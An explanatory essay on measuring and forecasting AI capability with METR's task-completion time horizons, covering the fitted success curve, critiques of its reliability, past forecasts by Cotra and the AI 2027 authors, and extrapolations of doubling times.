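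Optimists have a long record of mistakes too. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. The theorem prediction came true in 1996 if it covers the Robbins problem, an open question in algebra that a program settled that year. If it covers only conjectures as famous as those AI proved in 2026, it took nearly 70 years from the time Simon made it.

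### METR's time horizons

Test scores are a poor measure of how much work a model can do, and each test is useful only until models master it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes, which can be written as

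$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $b$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the probability is one half.

For example, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that its horizon for 80% success was only 25 minutes. A curve through these two points has $b\approx0.8$ and gives GPT-5 a 26% chance on an eight-hour task. Success therefore declines gradually as tasks get longer, rather than dropping suddenly at the horizon. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs, and agents usually finish faster than people do.

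*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports METR's latest results. METR had warned that its older tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it added longer and harder ones. On new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who tried METR's coding and optimization tasks.

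AI models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### How much the horizons can be trusted

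METR's estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than its estimates of any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for errors in how long tasks take people. The estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors are quite possible for long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. METR (2026) also lowered some recent horizons by up to 20% when it corrected a mistake in its statistical model.

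Doubling the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This can't explain the rapid growth in time horizons since March 2025, because the longest was already about an hour by then.

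A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with real work inside AI companies, using figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from Google. Naam concludes that at 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He had to reconstruct METR's horizons from a general index of model ability, so the exact ratios are doubtful.

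Critics replied that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, GPT-5 would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and the same curve would put its horizon at under five minutes instead of 25. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could reach 80% on tasks of any length. But a fixed share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. Naam says that OpenAI's in-house horizon also grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October.

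### Forecasts based on the horizons

METR's first results, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend from one hour would have given a forecast of about seven hours for November 2026. The actual horizon was 27 hours, nearly four times as long, although the tasks had changed.

Other forecasters expected too much. Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been good arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was little more than a quarter of that. In the same month, a commenter replying to tdo pointed out that AI had also fallen behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In that scenario, a model scores 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by the end of August 2025, but the best score so far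 was 75%.

Whether the *AI 2027* scenario was too fast or too slow depends on which of its predictions one checks. Fifteen months after it appeared, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written by some of the same people, suggested that it had been too slow. METR had estimated, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The update inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own forecasting model, less than three months old, had given this a probability below 4%. Naam, however, calculates that the task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times those in the companies' in-house data.

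In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and thought 15 to 40 hours the most likely range. Soon afterwards, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra then raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from the 27 hours METR measured in November, it will be about 35 hours at the end of the year. On those numbers, her first forecast was good and she then overcorrected. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because her new guess was about tasks like METR's old ones, and the November tasks were harder.

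### What happens if the trend continues

Small differences in the assumed growth rate soon lead to very different forecasts. After $m$ months, a horizon of 27 hours that doubles every $d$ months becomes

$$27\times2^{m/d}\ \text{hours}$$

The table compares METR's current rate with the older one. About 2,000 hours make up a year of full-time work.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Reaches 2,000 hours |
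|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours | October 2028 |
| 7 months | about 89 hours | about 290 hours | Mid-2030 |

The starting point matters less. If the true horizon today were 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, the date in the first row would move by only about four months.

Time horizons may also stop indicating how large a project AI agents can complete. Cotra points out that a typical one-hour task, such as finding one bug, is hard to divide among several people, while companies routinely divide projects that take months. A team of agents might therefore complete a 2,000-hour project even if each agent's own horizon is much shorter. She doubts this will fully work, because deciding how to divide a six-month project could itself be a two-month task.

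### When training methods change

A trend reflects the methods developers were using when it was measured. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size failed for this reason, since better-planned training runs produced a different result. The doubling time for METR's horizons has also shortened. According to Greenblatt, it was historically about 210 days, but fell to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

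A likely cause is reinforcement learning with verifiers, which became a major part of training during those years. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without such checks. A forecast based on METR's checkable tasks could therefore be accurate for software but much too optimistic for work that depends on judgment.

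Part of this speedup may also be temporary. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a developer's training budget, multiplying that spending by ten raises the total cost by only 9%. Once it takes up half the budget, the same increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Progress that came from expanding a cheap stage of training should slow when that stage becomes expensive, unless developers find another method they can scale up.

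AI that helps with AI research could push the trend in the other direction. Lifland and colleagues allowed for this effect in their model but still underestimated it, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. They now expect AI to be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. This forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, which METR says could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.
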